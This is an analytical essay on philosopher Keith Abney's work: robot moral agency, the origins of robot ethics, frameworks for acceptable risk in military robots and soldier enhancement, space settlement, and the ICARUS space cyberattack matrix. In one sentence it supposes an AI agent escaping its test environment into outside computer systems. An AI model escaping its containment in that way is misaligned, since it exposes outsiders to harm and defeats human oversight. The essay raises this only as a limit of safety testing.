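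That reservation weakens their argument considerably. Robots get their aims from people, so in practice the important decision is the engineer's. If the engineer must not build a robot that closes the hatch, it hardly matters that the robot would do nothing wrong by closing it. The argument is stronger for choices that no prohibition covers, such as which of two trapped groups to reach first.

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves's argument also conflicts with the Navy report's rejection of utilitarian calculation. They can reply that a robot that did something terrible to get the best results would not be guilty of a wrong, but they would still have to answer the report's practical objections to such calculation.

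Veruggio and Abney agree that a robot without the right kind of mind is not responsible for what it does. Their conditions for moral agency are self-consciousness, ethical reasoning and free, rational choice. These conditions mostly concern deliberation, and their abstract does not mention emotion. Some philosophers would object to the omission because they think nobody can really understand why cruelty is wrong without feeling something about it.

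Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, surveys this dispute and places Talbot, Jenkins and Purves among the skeptics who deny that robots without consciousness can be moral agents. Semler disagrees. Some earlier philosophers made room for artificial moral agents by loosening the definition of moral agency, but Semler keeps fairly strict conditions. Semler requires a moral agent to be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding, and argues that a being could meet these conditions without feeling anything.

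On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler points out that these states often involve no feeling. A traveler takes a passport to Zurich because they believe Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. Having moral concepts takes more than using the word "wrong" in the right places, and Semler suggests that it also requires at least the ability to tell moral rules from conventions. Semler does not claim that existing AI systems meet this standard.

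These examples show that particular beliefs and desires can occur without feeling. They are weaker evidence about a being that never feels anything, because the traveler and the teacher are conscious people whose unfelt beliefs and desires may depend on the rest of their mental lives. Still, Semler holds that skeptics must say which capacity needs feeling, and why. If none does, the argument for consequentialist robots fails at its first step, at least for a robot advanced enough to have all four capacities.

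Abney's position could be right under either result, though partly because it is vague. "Self-conscious" may mean only that a robot can track its own reasons and use them to decide, which Semler thinks is possible without feeling. But Veruggio and Abney also require a first-person perspective, and Semler uses "first-personal" to describe felt experience. Their abstract does not make clear which they meant. Allen's remark in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010) about what makes people moral agents, "Lots of theories, no consensus", is still accurate.

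### Was Abney a founder of the field?

Calling Abney a co-founder of robot ethics overstates his role, since he and his co-editors trace the literature back decades in the preface to their 2012 collection. The reader *Machine ethics and robot ethics* supports their account. Its opening part, on the field's foundations, includes Roger Clarke's 1993 and 1994 articles on Asimov's laws and a 2000 paper by Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser on artificial moral agents.

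Veruggio has a much stronger claim. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (2010), an interview with him and Fiorella Operto, he recalls chairing a 2004 symposium in Sanremo that brought roboticists and humanities scholars together to found a new applied ethics. He says the word "roboethics" did not exist before then. This is his account of his own importance, but the documents that followed support it. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005), written for a workshop in Barcelona, argued that roboticists should learn from nuclear physics and genetic engineering, where scientists had faced the ethical consequences of their work only under the pressure of dramatic events. A 2006 meeting in Genoa then produced *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a guide to the ethical problems of robotics.

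The Navy report came out at the end of 2008. *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2008), a chapter published that year, classified the field's problems in detail, based on several years of study. Its subtitle, "Social and Ethical Implications of Robotics", is nearly the same as that of the 2012 collection, "The Ethical and Social Implications of Robotics".

Much of the report's argument also started with Arkin, Wallach, Allen and Sparrow. In 2015, Simpson and Müller still called Sparrow's argument about responsibility the most important one against killer robots. The report's contribution was to discuss these ideas alongside military law and practical risk in a single long study, and to give its own answer to Sparrow. That made it an early contribution to the ethics of military robots, but robot ethics had already begun.

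*Robot Ethics*, the first collection, has a better claim to priority, though a limited one. MIT Press advertised it as the first book to bring together prominent experts from science and the humanities on the subject. The Cambridge collection *Machine Ethics*, which includes the chapter *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2011), had appeared several months earlier. But that book is mainly about giving machines a morality and whether they could have one, while *Robot Ethics* also covers privacy, sex, medical care and war. The editors later described *Robot Ethics* as the first comprehensive book on robot ethics, which is defensible given its broader scope.

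Veruggio, Asaro, Sparrow, Allen and Wallach had all worked on robot ethics before the Navy report, and Lin, Abney and Bekey, as editors, brought them together in one book that a student could use. "Early organizer" therefore describes Abney better than "co-founder", and it describes Lin and Bekey at least as well.

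## What has he written on risk, human enhancement and space?

Much of Abney's writing on these subjects rests on the idea that whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its size. This idea goes back to the Navy report, in which Lin and colleagues set out a framework for judging the dangers of military robots. They define risk as the probability of harm and safety as relative freedom from risk. No activity is perfectly safe, since even walking onto the lawn slightly raises the chance of death by meteorite. An army therefore has to decide which risks it may fairly impose, and on whom.

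### What makes a risk acceptable?

Lin and colleagues begin with consent. People usually object more to secondhand smoke than to smoking, even if the danger is smaller, because the passive smoker never agreed to it. Informed consent is a related factor: how much people must know about a danger before their agreement counts. The affected population also matters. A risk that is acceptable for soldiers may be unacceptable for civilians, because soldiers know that their role is dangerous and civilians have not taken on such a role. Two other factors are seriousness, or how bad the harm would be, and probability, or how likely it is. A 10-kilometer asteroid, for example, could wipe out humanity but is very unlikely to hit. Finally, someone has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

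In war, enemy soldiers have no right to know what weapons they face, and an army's own soldiers have no general right to safety from its weapons. The laws of war do not entitle civilians to know their level of danger either. Lin and colleagues conclude that the morality of using robots does not depend on informed consent. That inference from what the law requires to what is right is too quick. Elsewhere they suggest that armed sentry robots could guard a zone if everyone knew that the robots would treat trespassers as enemies, and such a warning matters because it lets civilians stay away.

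Who is affected matters more. Lin and colleagues hold that a robot must endanger civilians no more than human soldiers would, because civilians should not have to bear a soldier's risks. The kind of harm matters too. They accept lethal robots in principle but would condemn an automated torture device, even though death is usually the greater loss.

They consider three ways of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under a "good faith subjective standard", each individual decides, which doesn't help civilians who have no choice about the risk. Under a reasonable-person standard, a risk is acceptable if a fair, informed member of the community would accept it. An objective standard requires evidence or expert testimony, and they think it is the only plausible one for military robots.

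### The first-generation problem

The objective standard has a serious difficulty, which Lin and colleagues call the first-generation problem. Evidence that a machine is dangerous may not exist until it has hurt someone. They mention a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. A remote off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator uses it only after something has gone wrong.

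Their remedy is a long period of testing in artificial environments without people. The tests should be realistic and varied and get harder in stages, and contact with civilians should come only at the end. An army could deploy the robot once testing showed that its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's.

When Lin and colleagues propose this remedy, they say it should resolve the worries about safety in the literature. A few pages later they concede that a battlefield may differ greatly from any test site, and that nobody can test millions of lines of code in every possible use. The later passage is more convincing, because testing can reduce the number of first victims, but an army that deploys the robot is still experimenting on people nearby.

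They nevertheless decided against a moratorium on research, because many of the problems did not seem imminent enough to justify one and ethicists could study them while engineers kept working. They said a more precautionary approach might someday be right, but placed that day on "the distant horizon". They were judging the technology of 2008, so their decision does not commit Abney to opposing a pause on a different technology now.

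### From robots to AI

Abney took the framework beyond robots in "Conceptualizing AI Risk" (2018), a paper with Martin Ciupa. Ciupa and Abney present their method as a list of questions to ask about an AI system, then apply it in outline to an industrial case. The case concerns opaque deep-learning systems at a company that must comply with legal rules and industry standards. Even if such a system passed every test, the company might still be unable to explain a particular decision to a regulator.

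Abney's later talk, *AI/Robots and Ethics*, covers eight factors, according to a news report by SM2 Media. One is the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a situation, such as living on an earthquake fault. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as a rocket launch, and depends little or not at all on how long the transition takes. The distinction is useful in arguments about pausing research, because a delay gives people time to prepare for a step risk but prolongs any state risk that the new technology would have reduced.

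The talk also covers false positives and false negatives. An armed robot that mistakes a toy for a gun has made a false positive, and one that overlooks a real gun has made a false negative. Engineers can often reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. With this robot, fewer false positives would mostly protect civilians and fewer false negatives would mostly protect soldiers, so the choice depends partly on who should bear the risk.

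Waymo's driverless taxis show how the factors combine:

- **Consent:** Passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians and cyclists do not choose to share the street with the cars. Abney distinguishes people who know about a risk and object to it from people who are unaware of it, and a busy street may contain both.
- **Informed consent:** Few passengers could say what kinds of mistake the software makes.
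- **Affected population:** The people outside the car include children, and they get less of the benefit than the passengers do.
- **Step or state:** The danger is mostly a state risk, since it builds up with every mile, although a major software update is more like a step.
- **Seriousness and probability:** A crash can kill, and driving records allow an estimate of how often that will happen.
- **False positives and negatives:** A car may brake hard for a plastic bag, or fail to brake for a cyclist.
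- **Who decides:** Regulators and the company decide, and most of the people on the street have no direct say.

A lower crash rate than that of human drivers would be a strong argument for the taxis, but not a decisive one. If total injuries fell while injuries to cyclists rose, cyclists could reasonably object that the taxis were making other people safer by putting cyclists at greater risk.

Staged testing suits cars fairly well, because a company can start on a closed track and add traffic later. It suits AI agents less well, because if an agent got out of its test environment and into other computer systems, the test would expose outsiders to the risk it was supposed to measure.

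The last of the eight factors is existential risk, the risk of destroying Earth's intelligent life or permanently reducing its potential. Abney contrasts this with catastrophic risk, which covers terrible harms that would not make humans extinct. SM2 Media reports that he proposes responding to the dangers of AI with "responsible AI", meaning regulation and auditing to find and enforce good practices, and a "space backup", meaning settling space in case Earth's biosphere fails.

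### Enhanced soldiers

Abney applied the same factors to people before he turned to AI. In *Enhanced Warfighters*, Lin, Mehlman and Abney (2013) studied drugs, devices and other interventions that would make soldiers stronger, more alert or harder to hurt. Some were already in use. In a survey of 464 American fighter pilots from the 1991 Gulf War, 57% said they had taken the amphetamine Dexedrine at least once during the operation.

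In its press release, the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group calls Lin the lead author and Abney and Mehlman co-authors. The part on risk reuses the factors from the 2008 Navy report, often in the same words. Mehlman did not work on that report, so Lin and Abney probably contributed more to this part than he did.

In 2013, Lin and colleagues define risk more carefully. Professional analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by a measure of how bad it is. If an enhancement has a 15% chance of paralyzing a soldier, an army that gives it to 1,000 soldiers should expect to paralyze 150 of them, which might be unacceptable. At 0.5%, the expected number is five, and the army might call the enhancement safe enough. Lin and colleagues find this method useful but warn that it can suggest "false precision", because the real probabilities are often unknown. The method also ignores people's special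 concern for an identifiable victim, such as a wounded friend whom a soldier risks the whole unit to save.

They also changed their view of who decides, or at least of the state of the law. In 2008 they described the objective standard as the one most often defended in law and practice. In 2013 they described the reasonable-person standard that way and suggested combining the two, without explaining the change.

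Testing is a poor remedy for the risks of enhancement because every test of an enhanced soldier has a human subject, whereas engineers can test a robot with nobody around. Lin and colleagues propose long testing in simulated or controlled settings before enhanced soldiers have dangerous contact with unenhanced people. This would protect everyone except the soldiers being tested, who are by definition the first generation.

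The soldier's protection has to come from other rules. Lin and colleagues compare three models from bioethics. Medicine puts the patient first, and research ethics governs experiments meant to produce general knowledge. Public health allows individuals to be overridden to protect everyone, as in a quarantine, so it is the closest match for an army. Their framework draws on all three models and on risk assessment. An enhancement must be necessary for a legitimate military purpose, and its benefits must outweigh its risks. The army should preserve the soldier's dignity, keep burdens low, share risks and benefits fairly, and be as open as security allows, and officers must answer for abuses.

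Consent is also on the list, but in a limited role. The Navy's consent form for Dexedrine stated that taking the drug was voluntary and that nobody could punish pilots for refusing, but that a commander might then find them unfit to fly the mission. Lin and colleagues doubt that a pilot who had worked for years to fly would refuse. They also reject the suggestion that recruits consent in advance by enlisting after a general warning. They point out that telling recruits they might die in combat does not justify ordering them on suicide missions.

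They argue against a complete ban by comparing enhancement with military training, which already aims to transform people and can kill them. Between 1977 and 2001, exercise caused 139 of the 199 nontraumatic deaths among recruits in basic training. If a reasonably safe pill gave the same results as some forms of training, they find it hard to see what would be wrong with it. The comparison works for strength and endurance but less well for drugs that dull moral judgment, which they think it is appropriate to restrict.

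In a January 2013 interview with io9, Abney used "first generation" for a political habit in which "we wait until something terrible has happened" and then rush out a bad plan. In the Navy report, the phrase had meant a lack of evidence, which even a well-run society would face. Foresight can correct the political habit, but it cannot supply data about a machine that nobody has used, so the two problems need different remedies.

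Discussing enhanced soldiers, he also told io9 that arguments appealing "merely to sentiments or sensibilities are unimpressive". The remark suggests that he would resist Sparrow's later argument against killer robots, which relies on people's revulsion at them. Yet his own greatest fear was about an attitude, that armies would come to see enhanced soldiers as expensive tools and no longer as full persons. For Abney, a military robot can't be blamed because it is a tool, but it would be a moral disaster for a human being to have that status.

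### Astronauts and settlers

*Introduction to Astronaut Bioethics*, which Lin and Abney published in Slate in 2014, applies the question of acceptable risk to space travel. One repost credits only Lin (2014), but the version on Stanford's website names both authors. They argue that mission planners must consider legal and ethical risks as well as physical ones, and that some outcomes could be worse than exploding. An astronaut could suffocate, be stranded on the moon or go mad from isolation. Radiation and weak gravity could deform a child before birth, and the child would then grow up apart from the rest of humanity.

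A child born in a settlement is the hardest case for the framework. An adult volunteer can accept a high chance of death, as a test pilot does, but the child would bear the harm without having consented, for a project that other people chose.

Besides his 2017 chapter on robots in space, Abney co-edited a special journal issue on the human colonization of other worlds. Advocates of settling Mars often argue that people should do what is likely to make the human species last longest, and that settling Mars would do so. Most critics dispute the second claim. In 2019, Abney defended the claim that people should prioritize the species' survival, which many participants in the debate took for granted.

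The "space backup" in his talk on AI depends on both claims, and the second is weaker. A settlement would help only if it could survive without Earth. It would also have to be built in time, and Lin and colleagues' 2024 report on space cyberattacks cites a projection that Mars will have no colonies until around 2050. A settlement would also do little about catastrophic harms from AI that fall short of extinction, since nearly everyone would still be living on Earth. Regulation and auditing are the more useful of Abney's two proposals for the foreseeable future.

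### Cyberattacks in space

A settlement would depend on computers for its air and water, and Lin and colleagues mention a possible hack of a Martian colony's water system. Most of their 2024 report is about nearer targets, especially satellites. The report covers attacks on any part of a space system, including equipment on the ground. Russia reportedly attacked modems and routers belonging to Viasat, an American satellite internet company, about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe also lost service, and the attack disrupted remote monitoring of nearly 6,000 wind turbines.

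They identify seven reasons why such attacks are a growing problem. One is crowding, as countries and companies launched about 130 objects a year between 1965 and 2012 and nearly 2,600 a year in 2022 and 2023. Another is debris. Blowing up a satellite scatters fragments that can hit anyone's spacecraft, including the attacker's, so a hostile country has reason to hack the satellite instead. Distance also makes satellites hard to repair. In the Navy report, Abney and his co-authors had written that early mistakes are less serious in internet software than in robots because companies can patch the software. Many satellites also run software, but engineers can update it only within limits.

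The main contribution of the 2024 report is a method for anticipating attacks, which Lin and colleagues call the ICARUS matrix. It is a table whose five columns list who attacks, why, how, whom the attack harms, and which space service it affects. Each column has 20 entries. A user picks one entry from each of two or more columns and builds a story around them. There are 4,084,000 possible combinations, of which 3.2 million use all five columns. One combination is an insider, blackmail, tampering with the software supply chain, a scientific organization, and asteroid detection. A planner might then imagine a blackmailed engineer who hides code in a telescope's software so that it fails to report an approaching asteroid.

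The matrix is another response to the first-generation problem. Unlike testing, which looks for faults in a machine that already exists, it helps defenders think of attacks that nobody has tried. Lin and colleagues complain that public discussion usually stops at jamming or faking signals and vague mentions of satellite hacking. They describe 42 scenarios of their own to get others started.

The figure of four million is less impressive than it sounds because it counts prompts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some make no sense, such as terrorists covering up an attack that they want people to notice. The matrix also assigns no probabilities. A defense agency with a limited budget would still have to work out which attacks were likely, how much harm they would do and to whom.

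Abney's share of this work is hard to isolate because none of the main sections is signed. His co-authors include specialists in computer security and spacecraft, who probably supplied most of the technical material. He and Lin had shared the work's concern with anticipating harm since 2008.
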